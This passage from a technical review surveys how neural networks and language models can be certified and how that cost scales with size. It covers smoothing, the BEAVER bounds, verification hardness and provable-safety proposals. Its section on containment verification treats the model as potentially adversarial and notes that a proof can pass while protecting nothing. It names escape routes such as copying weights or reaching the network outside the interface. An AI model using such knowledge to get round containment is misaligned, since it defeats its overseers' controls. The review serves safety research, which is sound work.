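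With 10,000 samples at σ = 0.5, no radius can exceed 1.6, the same limit as for image classifiers. Seferis and colleagues report an average radius similar to that of the classifiers Cohen and colleagues smoothed. Their certified system, which combines Llama 3.2 with the labelling model Gemma 2, has about 20 billion parameters, 23 times as many as the combined network of Carlini and colleagues. Kimi K3 has 140 times as many parameters as Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2 combined.

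### Bounding the probability of a forbidden response

A language model usually picks each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can produce both acceptable and unacceptable responses. Testers often estimate the risk of an unacceptable response by sampling, but a small sample can easily miss rare ones. BEAVER instead adds up the probabilities of specific responses to compute deterministic lower and upper bounds on the chance that a response satisfies a rule.

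The rule can be any deterministic program that reads the complete response. BEAVER starts with the empty response and repeatedly extends the most probable unfinished one, using one forward pass to obtain the probability of every possible next token. The program checks each completed response. BEAVER adds the probability of a permitted response to the lower bound and subtracts the probability of a forbidden one from the upper bound.

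Wadhwa and colleagues illustrate this with an invented model that must write a command to list the files in a folder. The rule forbids commands that delete files, change permissions or access the password file.

| Forward passes so far | Response just checked | Its probability | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | Lists all files | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1 |
| 3 | Lists visible files | 0.18 | 0.48 | 1 |
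| 7 | Prints the home folder's name | 0.10 | 0.58 | 1 |
| 8 | Deletes the home folder | 0.09 | 0.58 | 0.91 |

BEAVER stops at this point because every unresolved sequence has a probability below 0.08, the tolerance chosen for the example. Together these sequences still have a probability of 0.33, which is the gap between the bounds. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order of extending sequences reaches a given tolerance in fewer forward passes.

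The experiments covered five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters and three rules: a response must not contain an email address from a leaked collection, match known patterns of insecure code, or receive a high score from a toxicity classifier. Each rule had 300 prompts, which combined ordinary benchmark requests with adversarial system prompts. Responses were limited to 16 tokens for the email rule and 32 for the other two.

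The next table gives the toxicity results. A prompt is undecided if the bounds do not determine whether its response has at least a 90 per cent chance of being non-toxic.

| Model | Parameters | Average lower bound | Average upper bound | Undecided prompts, of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 0.684 | 0.908 | 104 |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 0.031 | 0.317 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5 | 14 billion | 0.004 | 0.394 | 38 |
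| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30 billion | 0.566 | 0.786 | 133 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 0.022 | 0.237 | 20 |

The gaps range from 0.22 to 0.39 and do not grow with model size. Bounds this wide can still show that Llama 3.3 usually produces toxic text on these deliberately hostile prompts. They are less useful when a model behaves fairly well, and more than a third of the prompts remained undecided for both Qwen3 models. On insecure code, 120 to 161 of the 300 prompts were undecided for each model.

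Some of the gap may arise because BEAVER keeps only the most probable tokens at each step, up to 99 per cent of the total probability and no more than 500 tokens, and counts the rest as unresolved. If every step dropped a full 1 per cent, about 27 per cent of the probability would be unresolved after 32 tokens.

Response length is a more serious limit than model size. Suppose the most likely token always has a probability of 0.9. The most likely 32-token response then has a probability of 0.034, but at 66 tokens this falls below 0.001, the tolerance Wadhwa and colleagues used for toxicity and code. BEAVER would stop before completing any response of that length, and the bounds would remain at 0 and 1 unless shorter responses had narrowed them. Ordinary chatbot answers are often several hundred tokens long.

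Reasoning models reason at length before they answer, so Wadhwa and colleagues sampled the reasoning and computed bounds only for the answer that followed. They tested two such models. Among cases where the reasoning contained secure draft code, 22 per cent for one model and 49 per cent for the other still had a proven chance of more than 10 per cent that the final answer would break the code rule.

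Within its length limit, BEAVER is efficient, taking about two minutes per prompt for toxicity and code and needing only two H100 GPUs for Llama 3.3. Wadhwa and colleagues compared it with a verifier that samples complete responses and adds up their probabilities. BEAVER proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky on toxicity, with less than a quarter of the forward passes, and 1.2 times as many on insecure code.

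BEAVER needs the probability of each next token, so outsiders cannot use it on a closed model that returns only text, although the developer can. Its bounds hold only for the tested weights and the model's unmodified probabilities. Changing the sampling temperature makes unlikely tokens more or less common, so the developer would then have to recompute the bounds.

BEAVER does not certify robustness, because its bounds for one prompt do not apply to a prompt that differs by one word. Wadhwa and colleagues extend it to many prompts by random sampling. From the 300 prompts on the email rule, they conclude with 95 per cent confidence that every model is risky on at least 42 per cent of the prompts in the collection they sampled from. This result does not cover prompts from outside that collection, which an attacker can choose.

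### Why nobody can query every prompt

Each extra token multiplies the number of possible prompts by the size of the vocabulary. Kimi K3's vocabulary has 160,000 tokens, so there are about 10⁵²⁰⁴ different prompts of 1,000 tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a verifier which can only query the model may have to try every prompt to prove a property for all of them. The model could fail on any prompt the verifier skips.

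Smoothing avoids this limit near a given prompt because changing a few tokens can shift the vote only by a limited amount. For a 20-token prompt and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are about 480 billion ways to replace up to two tokens, and a million samples can be enough to certify all of them. The guarantee does not cover the rest of the roughly 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token prompts.

Agarwal and colleagues argue that verifying a claim about all permitted inputs is feasible only when those inputs have a compact description, such as a formal grammar, that a verifier can reason about as a whole. They propose converting the language model into a weighted automaton, a machine with a finite number of states in which each token moves the machine between states with numerical weights. Existing algorithms can compare such machines and check some of their properties without listing every string.

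The conversion first rewrites attention as a calculation that reads one token at a time and keeps running totals. It then fills a large table with the model's output for every combination of a beginning and an ending up to a chosen length. If a few patterns account for most of the table, a small automaton can approximate it. A separate statistical test compares samples from the original model with the automaton's distribution.

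The table brings back the exponential growth. For a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and beginnings and endings of at most two tokens, it has about 6 × 10¹⁸ entries, each of which requires running the model. The conversion also covers only transformers with one attention layer, and its running totals use the last token's query from the start, so they must be recalculated from the beginning for every new token. Agarwal and colleagues have not tried it on a real language model. They suggest that randomised algorithms, or regularities in how transformers use attention, might make the table unnecessary.

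## Whether certification cost grows faster than model size

Certifying a larger model nearly always takes more compute, because even running it once does. It is therefore more useful to measure certification overhead, which is the compute for certified training divided by that for ordinary training, or the compute for certification divided by that for one ordinary forward pass. If the overhead stays constant as models grow, a developer with enough compute to train and run a frontier model probably has enough to certify it too, but if it rises with size, each new generation of models will be harder to certify.

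### Overhead by method

The next table compares the main methods. Several of its entries are estimates, which the paragraphs below it explain.

| Method | Training overhead | Forward passes per certificate | Extra memory | What raises the overhead | What gets worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | About 3 times | About 2 | Two values per neuron instead of one | Nothing in the network's size | Looseness, with depth |
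| Lipschitz network (LipNeXt) | A few per cent | 1 | Five matrices per weight matrix in training, instead of three | Width, slowly | Overfitting, unless the data also grow |
| Randomized smoothing | Little or none | 10,000 to 100,000 | Almost none | Radius and confidence | L-infinity radius, with input dimension |
| Linear bounds (CROWN) | None required | Up to half the number of neurons | Up to one coefficient for every pair of neurons | Number of neurons | Looseness, with depth |
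| Complete verification | None required | Up to 2ᵘ times the cost of the bounds, for u unstable neurons | Slopes for every neuron and case | Number of unstable neurons | Share of undecided inputs |

Interval training runs the network normally and also computes the bounds, which takes about as much work as two more passes. This ratio doesn't change with network size, but the bounds get looser as the network gets deeper. Vorobyov and Ilyushin describe interval bounds as widening like ρᵏ over k layers. Here ρ is the spectral radius of |W|, the factor by which repeated multiplication by |W| eventually stretches a vector. At Kimi K3's depth of 93 layers, a ρ of only 1.1 would widen the bounds about 7,000 times. Training therefore has to restrict the weights more tightly in deeper networks.

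For Lipschitz networks there is a direct measurement. Hu and colleagues doubled LipNeXt from one to two billion parameters, and the time per epoch rose from 8.9 to 17.8 minutes, so the cost per parameter stayed the same. The overhead can still grow slowly with width. Keeping a matrix of width w orthogonal takes up to five extra matrix multiplications per update, or 5w³ individual multiplications. Ordinary training on B images with P positions each takes about 3BPw², so the overhead is

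5w / (3BP).

This is about 4 per cent for the two-billion-parameter network, which has a width of 5,792, with 1,000 images per update and 256 positions. The percentage rises in proportion to the width unless the batch also grows.

The number of votes smoothing needs depends on the desired radius and confidence. Smoothing Kimi K3, which has 104 billion active parameters, on a 1,000-token prompt with 10,000 noisy copies would take about 10¹⁸ multiplications if each copy needed only one output token. In the example of the 400-terabyte matrix, linear bounds would need about as many multiplications to carry their coefficients back through a single large weight matrix.

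Linear bounds take so much computation because CROWN starts a separate backward pass for every hidden neuron it bounds. In a dense network with d layers of h neurons each, bounding one neuron in layer k takes about as much computation as running an input through k layers. Bounding all the neurons takes about as much as hd/2 ordinary forward passes, or half the number of neurons. For a network with 100 layers of 1,000 neurons, that is about 50,000 passes.

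In a network with d layers of width h, one forward pass takes about dh² multiplications, so the total certification cost across its dh neurons is proportional to d²h³. Doubling the parameters by adding layers multiplies the cost by four, and doubling them by widening the layers multiplies it by 2.8. In a transformer, doubling the prompt length doubles the number of neuron values, so the cost roughly quadruples while the parameter count stays the same.

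A verifier can avoid most of this growth by skipping stable neurons, or by taking the ranges of the hidden neurons from interval bounds and running backward passes only for the final comparisons between outputs. With the second method, the overhead depends on the number of outputs instead of the number of neurons, but the bounds are looser.

### What NP-completeness implies

Complete verification has the worst theoretical scaling of these methods. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete by showing that such a network can encode 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic. The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause has a form such as "a or b or not c".

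In the encoding, each variable becomes an input that is close to 1 for true and 0 for false. The clause "a or b or not c" becomes

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)),

which is 1 if at least one of the three alternatives is true and 0 if none is. The network adds up the results for all n clauses, and the verifier has to decide whether the sum can reach n. Two more ReLUs for each variable keep its input close to 0 or 1. A verifier that quickly decided every such question would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly too.

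A formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses needs only about 600 ReLUs in this encoding, so verification can be hard even for very small networks. The weights in the proof are chosen to encode a formula, so the theorem doesn't establish how hard it is to verify networks whose weights come from training on data.

Trained networks are often much easier to verify than the worst case. Katz and colleagues verified properties of 45 aircraft-control networks with 300 ReLUs each, when earlier tools could handle only 10 to 20 hidden neurons. Checking all 2³⁰⁰ cases would have been impossible, but their solver could ignore or discard many ReLUs, which made the search at least ten times smaller.

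The difficulty of certification also depends on the training method. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) reports that one exact verifier was fast on networks trained with a loss based on provable bounds and much slower on normally trained ones. This matters for frontier models, which developers train without such a loss.

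The NP-completeness of exact verification also does not limit incomplete methods, which avoid the exponential search by accepting a smaller certified radius than the true one. LipNeXt's certificate, for example, takes one forward pass, even though finding the exact robust radius of the same network could be intractable.

### The convex relaxation barrier

More computation does not always tighten an incomplete method's bounds. Salman and colleagues studied methods that replace each nonlinear function with a convex region containing it, one layer at a time. This large family includes IBP and CROWN. The tightest convex region for a ReLU is a triangle, bounded below by the ReLU itself and above by CROWN's upper line. No method in the family can prove more than a solver that uses all the triangles at once, a limit called the convex relaxation barrier.

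The earlier example z = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) − x, with x between −1 and 1, shows the barrier in a tiny network. The true value of z is always 0, but at x = 0 the triangles allow the first ReLU to be 0 and the second to be 0.5, which gives z = −0.5. α-CROWN had already reached this bound, so searching longer for better slopes would not have helped.

To find out how much the barrier matters, Salman and colleagues used more than 22 CPU-years to compute the best possible bounds for a range of networks on MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10. These bounds were only slightly better than those of a much faster method. The smallest perturbations that attacks found were still 1.5 to 5 times as large as those the faster method could rule out. Weak attacks may explain some of that difference, but a large gap also remained where the researchers could run exact solvers.

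Methods outside the family can pass the barrier, including case-splitting and methods that describe several neurons together. The barrier does not apply to randomized smoothing. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) introduced a tighter description of each individual neuron, and its fast algorithm proved more than any method limited by the barrier could. The paper also notes that finding the tightest relaxation of a whole network is as hard as verifying the network exactly, so closing the remaining gap eventually takes a lot of computation.

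These experiments used small networks, so they don't show whether the barrier becomes a bigger problem as networks grow. The competition results for CNN7 on CIFAR-10 suggest that it can, at least at the smaller radius, where the wider version timed out more often.

### Why robustness may require more parameters

So far, size has only been an obstacle. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a network may also need to be large in order to be robust. If a network with p parameters fits n training examples of dimension d closely enough, then, leaving out constants and logarithms, its Lipschitz constant is at least about

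√(nd/p).

In classical theory, about n parameters are enough to fit n examples. Keeping the network's Lipschitz constant near 1 requires about nd parameters, where d is the input dimension, and halving the constant requires four times as many.

The proof relies on isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions that makes a slowly changing function take nearly the same value on almost all of the data. If the labels are partly random, a fixed function with Lipschitz constant L matches all n labels with probability at most about exp(−nd/L²). A family of networks with p parameters contains, in effect, about eᵖ different functions, so one of them is likely to match the labels only if p is at least about nd/L².

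Bubeck and Sellke also show that distillation can't avoid the law, because training a small network to imitate a large one improves the trade-off by at most a logarithmic factor. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) proved versions of the law without assuming isoperimetry. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) extended it to predictors with several outputs and to dependent training examples.

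For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke estimated that good robust models would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, compared with 0.1 to 1 billion in the robust networks of 2021. They multiplied the dataset's 14 million images by its effective dimension, the number of directions in which photographs meaningfully vary, which they put a couple of orders of magnitude below the 200,000 values in an image. They called this reasoning highly speculative. For MNIST, it gave 1 to 10 million parameters, while networks in experiments by Madry and colleagues became robust at roughly 0.2 to 3 million.

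The ImageNet figure depends heavily on the assumed effective dimension and number of training images. Bubeck and Sellke mention a published estimate of about 40 for ImageNet's effective dimension, which would reduce the requirement to 560 million parameters. Using the total number of values in an image as the dimension would raise it to 2.8 trillion. The 1,000-category version of ImageNet has only about 1.3 million training images, which divides all of these figures by 11. The two-billion-parameter LipNeXt may therefore already be large enough.

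The scale of the data matters as well. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* states the bound with its constants:

Lipschitz constant ≥ (ε/512) √(nd/(cQ)).

Here Q is roughly p times a logarithm, ε measures how far the fit goes below the noise in the labels, and c grows with the square of the spread of the data. The standard examples use data with a diameter of about 1. If full-size photographs filled the cube of possible pixel values, their diameter would be √150,528, or about 388. Then c would grow in proportion to d, so c and d would cancel, leaving a lower limit of about √(n/p).

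On this scale, a Lipschitz constant of 1 requires about as many parameters as the number of training images, n. A certified radius of R, measured in pixel values, requires about nR². The 1/512 in the proven bound weakens the requirement further, although constants like this often come from the method of proof. The law therefore probably does not explain LipNeXt's low certified accuracy at radius 1. It would require many more parameters at a radius of 50 or 100, which is large enough to cover changes that people notice.

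The law also applies only to networks whose training error is below the noise level in the labels. Bubeck and Sellke note that stopping training early could prevent this. But Lipschitz networks often underfit, and Hu and colleagues describe this happening even on datasets as small as CIFAR-100.

### Lost accuracy and a trillion-parameter LipNeXt

A network that can be certified in one forward pass can still lose much of its ordinary accuracy. On ImageNet, LipNeXt trained for radius 1 has less than half the ordinary accuracy of BEiT large without smoothing. Larger versions recover some of the loss. On 400 ImageNet classes, LipNeXt's ordinary accuracy rose by about 11 points as it grew from 67 million to one billion parameters.

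Hu and colleagues found that doubling LipNeXt from one to two billion parameters raised certified accuracy at radius 1 by 1.3 points, to 22.4 per cent. Reaching a frontier scale of a trillion parameters would take about nine more doublings. If each added another 1.3 points, certified accuracy would rise by about 12 points, to roughly 34 per cent. Carlini and colleagues already certify 54.3 per cent at this radius with 857 million parameters, although their guarantee is probabilistic. LipNeXt would need about 50 quadrillion parameters to match them at the same rate of improvement.

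A single doubling is weak evidence for such a long extrapolation. If both networks were tested on all 50,000 validation images, sampling error alone means the true gain could be between about 0.8 and 1.8 points, or 7 to 16 points over nine doublings. Differences between training runs would add to this uncertainty.

The gain could also shrink because of overfitting. A trillion-parameter network would have almost 800,000 parameters for every ImageNet training image. On CIFAR-10, quadrupling LipNeXt's size lowered certified accuracy at the largest radius, but not once Hu and colleagues added generated images to the training data. More data could preserve or even increase the gain, but nobody has tested this for LipNeXt on ImageNet.

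Nearly all the growth would also have to come from width, because adding layers stopped helping at about 64 blocks. With 32 blocks, a trillion-parameter LipNeXt would have about 125,000 channels at each position, although each 14 by 14 pixel patch contains only 588 input values. Keeping its matrices orthogonal would increase the computation needed for training by up to 80 per cent, instead of 4 per cent, at the batch size assumed above.

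Accuracy would probably be a bigger obstacle than computation. If training time stayed proportional to the number of parameters, 400 epochs would take about 2,300 days on one machine with eight H100 GPUs, or a little over two days on a thousand such machines. Keeping the matrices orthogonal would raise the thousand-machine time to about four days. A frontier developer could afford that, but the resulting classifier would probably be much less accurate than an ordinary one.

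### The gap from 2019 to 2026

If certification cost always grew faster than model size, certified networks should have fallen steadily behind frontier models. The next table compares the sizes of certified networks and well-known language models from the same period. The certified networks are the largest ones with a deterministic certified accuracy in the comparisons by Gowal and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues. OpenAI, Google and Moonshot AI published the sizes of the language models.

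| Year | Largest certified network | Parameters | Frontier model | Total parameters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Interval-trained network, CIFAR-10 | 17 million | GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | 90 |
| 2021 | SOC, CIFAR-10 | 27 million | GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 6,500 |
| 2022 | CPL, CIFAR-10 | 236 million | PaLM | 540 billion | 2,300 |
| 2025 | SLL (2023), Tiny ImageNet | 236 million or 1.1 billion | Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 4,200 or 900 |
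| 2026 | LipNeXt, ImageNet | 2.1 billion | Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,300 |

There are two figures for 2025 because reports of SLL's size conflict. The ratio for 2019 depends on which language model counts as the frontier. Using Google's T5, which was published that October and had 11 billion parameters, would raise the ratio to about 650.

The gap widened sharply when language models grew from GPT-2 to GPT-3. Between 2021 and 2026, however, the largest certified network grew about 80-fold, while the frontier models in the table grew 16-fold. Most of the certified growth came in a few large steps. Hu and colleagues note that most Lipschitz-based systems still use networks of at most 32 million parameters. A larger certified network is also not always an advance, since SLL set a size record but certified fewer Tiny ImageNet photographs than much smaller networks did.

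Smoothed systems have scaled differently. The largest described earlier had about 25 million parameters in 2019, 857 million in 2022 and 20 billion in 2025. GPT-2, PaLM and Kimi K2, from the same years, were about 60, 630 and 50 times as large.

A model with one trillion parameters is about 500 times as large as the largest deterministically certified network in 2026. Kimi K3 is 1,300 times as large by total parameters but only 48 times as large by active parameters. If the certified network has to be an ordinary ReLU network trained on ImageNet, as in De Palma's work, the ratio of total parameters is about 80,000.

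### Published ceilings

*Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025), a survey of malicious components hidden in a network's structure, puts the limit for formal verifiers at roughly 10 million parameters. It says that beyond this size verifiers either time out or overestimate the possible outputs too much, and concludes that modern image classifiers and all current language models are effectively unverifiable. The limit is a rule of thumb for solvers and bound-propagation methods, and does not cover randomized smoothing or specially built Lipschitz networks.

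Even for those verifiers, whether a network has more or fewer than 10 million parameters is a poor predictor of whether they can solve its instances. In the verification competition, α,β-CROWN solved every instance for VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters, though some instances allowed only one pixel to change. For CIFAR-100 residual networks with fewer than 4 million parameters, it left more than a third of the instances undecided. Most instances also went unsolved for the image transformer, which has about 8,000 weights in its single block.

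The number of unstable neurons explains these results better than the number of parameters does. That number depends on the perturbation radius, how many input values may change, and how the developer trained the network. The limit of 10 million parameters may even be too high for ordinarily trained networks when perturbations can affect the whole image.

He, Fan and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly, in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, that deterministic safety proofs for robots and autonomous vehicles rapidly become slower and more conservative as systems grow. In their argument, much of the added difficulty comes from the environment, because the number of situations to consider rises exponentially with the number of variables that describe it. A larger model adds to the problem, but a small controller on a busy street would face it too.

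He and colleagues instead propose proving that the probability of failure is below a chosen threshold. The number of trials needed then depends on how rare failures must be, not on the size of the model. They cite one failure per billion flight hours as a threshold for aircraft. Showing by direct sampling that an aircraft meets this threshold, with 95 per cent confidence, would take about three billion flight hours without a failure.

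Childress and colleagues suggest dividing a large network into blocks, proving a guarantee for each and combining the results. If each proof took a similar amount of computation, the total would grow only in proportion to the number of blocks. However, each block's guarantee would have to hold for every output the previous block's guarantee allows. IBP already works this way, with one layer per block, and its bounds widen because each layer passes on only a range for each neuron. Larger blocks would lose less information between proofs, but each proof would be harder.

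## What the gap means for certifying general-purpose AI

Kimi K3 has about 1,300 times as many parameters as LipNeXt, the largest network with a deterministic certificate. Some researchers doubt that anyone will prove anything useful about models so large. Others would use AI to search for the proofs, accept weaker guarantees, or verify the software around the model instead of the model.

### The case that weights are intractable

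In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the Python testing tool Hypothesis, argued that model weights are "completely intractable to reason about". He said that even a model with a few billion parameters is far larger than verification tools can usefully handle. He was giving a personal view, and he supports using formal verification alongside other approaches.

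LipNeXt is nearly that large and has certificates, so parameter count alone does not rule out a proof. But Hu and colleagues designed it for certification. Size is a much stronger objection for language models trained in the ordinary way, since attempts to certify a whole model from its weights have apparently not gone beyond GPT-2 small.

Hatfield-Dodds also objected to proofs that treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact, saying their conclusions would be irrelevant to the real system. Murray's results support this objection mainly for the 16-bit numbers common in large models. At that precision, his method of accounting for rounding could not certify anything.

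Proving that even a small AI model won't cause harm also requires a mathematical description of the world in which it acts, and someone then has to show that the description is accurate. Hatfield-Dodds objects that this only replaces one problem with another. He would rather list the specific threats and examine why each one would or wouldn't occur.

Hatfield-Dodds's main example is a proposal in *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) that DNA synthesis machines should not operate without a proof of safety. He replied that proving a DNA sequence safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since biologists don't yet know what much of our own genetic material does.

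A narrower requirement would avoid this difficulty. A machine could reject every sequence that matches a list of known pathogens, and proving that its software does so would not require a model of the human body. However, the proof would not cover new pathogens, which matter most if an AI system is designing the sequence.

### Using AI to find the proofs

Tegmark and Omohundro partly agree with Hatfield-Dodds about weights. They consider language models too messy internally for easy formal verification, and expect that the powerful systems people eventually deploy with proofs will generally not be neural networks. Neural networks would discover useful algorithms, and AI would rewrite these as ordinary code with a proof that the code meets its specification. Secure hardware would run the code only after checking the proof.

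The plan relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find. A checker can be a small, simple program, and it rejects an invalid proof however capable the AI that wrote it, so people wouldn't need to trust that AI. They would still have to decide what the code should do. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to keep control of this step, with AI helping them notice missing requirements.

AI has become much better at finding proofs. Tegmark and Omohundro cite systems that proved 56.5 per cent of theorems from the MetaMath library in 2020 and 82.6 per cent in 2022. In November 2026, Google DeepMind used a system called AlphaProof Code to verify parts of Signal's encrypted messaging protocol in four weeks, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, which is based on an Ars Technica article. The system found no new flaws in those parts. When the researchers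 ran it on older versions with known flaws, it identified the flaws and showed that the protocol could not pass verification with them.

The project covered only part of the Signal app, and people reviewed the work at key stages. Earlier verification by the Signal Foundation also sped up the project. Cryptographic protocols suit this approach unusually well, because cryptographers have already defined precisely the guarantees they want. The result is good evidence that AI can help verify conventional software, but the project didn't test whether anyone can reproduce the abilities of a large neural network in such software.

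Tegmark and Omohundro expect mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their answers, to make that conversion possible. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit software will match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. If he is right, developers will keep deploying neural networks for those tasks, and someone will still have to deal with their risks.

Better proof search could also help certify neural networks directly, but only where a proof of manageable length exists. A single input can show that a network is not robust, but showing that a network is robust may require a longer proof. Because verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, most complexity theorists would expect some robust networks to have no short proof of their robustness in any proof system. Developers can avoid this problem by designing networks that have short proofs, as Hu and colleagues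 did with LipNeXt.

Another option is to leave the network unverified and require a proof for each action it recommends. Suppose a language model writes a railway timetable. A checker can confirm that no two trains occupy the same section of track at once, and the check takes the same amount of computation whether the model has a billion parameters or a trillion. But the method needs a precise test of whether an output is safe, and nobody has one for medical advice or a political essay.

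### Weaker guarantees and the Safeguarded AI programme

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) presents the most detailed framework for this kind of work. In it, a world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

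Dalrymple and colleagues accept either a proof that harm is impossible or a proven upper limit on the probability of harm as the verifier's guarantee. Where neither is available, they accept an estimate of such a limit that converges to the right value as the computation continues. This last option is much weaker, because convergence alone doesn't bound the error when the computation stops.

Proponents of a world model prefer it to testing alone because test results may not carry over when conditions change. An autonomous car that has driven a million miles safely could become less safe if other drivers start to behave more aggressively around such cars. Proponents also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. Better engineering theory later reduced failures to below 0.4 per cent per decade, although bridge engineers had no complete model of the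 world.

Part of their answer to the objection about world models is that the model can overstate the danger. For example, a model of a car's brakes could assume a longer stopping distance than any measured on the road. If the true distance is always shorter, a proof based on the assumption remains valid. But as with loose bounds in a neural network, too much caution may make it impossible to certify any useful system. Overstating the danger also helps only with dangers that the modellers have thought to include.

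Dalrymple took a version of this idea to the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where he led a programme called Safeguarded AI. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports £59 million in backing for the programme and lists nine teams working on applications. One Oxford team planned to verify AI that manages business processes, using probabilistic models and PRISM, an existing verification tool. Another planned to coordinate electric vehicles, heat pumps and home batteries on the power grid. Both projects cover limited domains, where a useful world model is far easier to build than for a general-purpose assistant.

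ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme changed direction in November 2025. *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) announced that the programme would stop investing in specialised AI systems to use its verification tools and would expand the tools instead. ARIA attributed the change to the speed of frontier AI progress, presumably because general models could soon use the tools without special development.

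ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme originally aimed to show that frontier AI could bring economic benefits in safety-critical domains, according to Ammann, who now directs it, in *Safeguarded AI*. The same source says the updated programme concentrates on a mathematical toolkit and its use in cybersecurity. This work is closer to verifying conventional software, where the Signal project has already had some success, and does not require certifying a frontier model's weights.

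### Proving the software around the model

An AI agent acts through a program called an agentic framework. When the model outputs a request to read a file or send a message, the framework carries it out or blocks it. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) proposes verifying this program without assuming anything about the model.

Their proof treats the model as a procedure that can return any action at any time, so the framework must obey a safety policy whatever the model returns, even if the model is adversarial. The proof shows by induction that the policy holds however many actions the model takes. The framework starts in a permitted state, and from any permitted state, any action by the model leads only to permitted effects and another permitted state. A further proof connects this simplified account to a more detailed description of the framework's code.

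Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a small framework, using an interface with only four types of action. The policy allowed the agent to read files only inside a chosen folder, call only approved tools and take no more than a fixed number of steps. The framework would block a request from the model for a password file outside the folder.

Claude models wrote the specifications and proofs, and the verification language Dafny checked them. Across four runs on two small agent programs, Dafny took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds to check each path through a program, and every final proof passed. Writing the proofs used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens per run. None of these figures depends on the size of the model the framework controls, so the same proof would cover a small language model or Kimi K3.

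The proof limits what the framework does with the model's answers, but unlike a robustness certificate, it does not limit how those answers may change. It assumes that every external effect passes through the verified interface, so the guarantee does not apply if an agent can reach the network by another route or exploits a flaw in the operating system. Moon and Varshney therefore recommend running the framework inside a sandbox, which isolates it from the rest of the computer.

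The guarantee also depends heavily on how narrow the interface is. If one of the approved tools is a general command line, the proof establishes only that the agent used an approved tool, which it could still use to delete files or copy secrets. Most useful coding agents need something like a command line. Frameworks with dozens of action types would also require many more cases in the proof, and Moon and Varshney have not yet tested the method on such a framework.

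Even a narrow interface leaves the content of permitted actions unchecked. A policy can restrict an agent to approved email addresses, but it can't check whether an email is truthful or manipulative. Moon and Varshney explicitly exclude such properties, and they expect containment to work best against harms that require a forbidden action, such as copying model weights to an unapproved server.

The experiments also showed how a valid proof can fail to protect anything. In one test, the AI writing the specification never filled in a field that the safety rule was supposed to check. A rule such as "every recorded file is inside the permitted folder" is automatically true if the specification never records any files. The proof passed Dafny and three additional checks designed to catch poor specifications. Moon and Varshney had hidden the framework's code from the AI while it wrote the safety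 rule, but this only partly prevented such problems. They propose also checking that each rule applies to at least one reachable case.

### What a certificate would leave open at any size

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certified robustness would not amount to security even if researchers closed the size gap and could certify a trillion-parameter model's answers as easily as a small image classifier's. One reason is that an adversarial example can have a certificate too.

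An attacker could alter a photograph of a cat by an L2 distance of 3 so that the network classifies it as a dog. If the network also classifies every image within a distance of 1 of the altered photograph as a dog, the wrong answer receives a valid certificate. The user sees only the altered photograph, so they cannot tell from the certificate that an attack took place.

A certificate does rule out the possibility that a smaller attack changed the answer. If the attacker could have changed the photograph by at most 1, the original is in the certified set and gets the same answer. A certificate is therefore useful when something outside the model limits the attacker. Usually nothing does when a user accepts images or text from strangers. The answer could also have been wrong before any attack.

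Certificates can help an attacker, because they show where not to search for adversarial examples. Cullen and colleagues recommend revealing them only to people with trusted access to the model. They also worry that the word "guarantee" will lead organisations to neglect other protections, and they call the likely result "security theater". They accept that a partial improvement in security is still an improvement, but think the false confidence could outweigh it. This concern is plausible, but they present no measurements of how certificates affect users' behaviour.

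A more basic problem for general-purpose models is that an answer can be stable without being acceptable. A model that gives the same dangerous instructions for every small variation of a request is perfectly robust to those variations. Robustness to larger changes can also be undesirable, because adding the word "not" to a request should usually change the answer.

Certifying a model as safe would require a formal property that separates acceptable from unacceptable behaviour in every situation the model might encounter. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) write in *Safety Cases* that they know of no formal property that would provide a complete argument for a model's trustworthiness, and that identifying one may not be feasible because AI systems operate in complex real-world environments.

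Dalrymple and colleagues also acknowledge this difficulty. A rule that an AI system must never cause harm needs formal definitions of "cause" and "harm", and they say neither is easy to formalise in general. They suggest using several specifications at once, or learning a range of possible specifications and accounting for the uncertainty. This could reduce the damage from an error in any one specification, but not from an omission they all share.

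### How far the impossibility arguments reach

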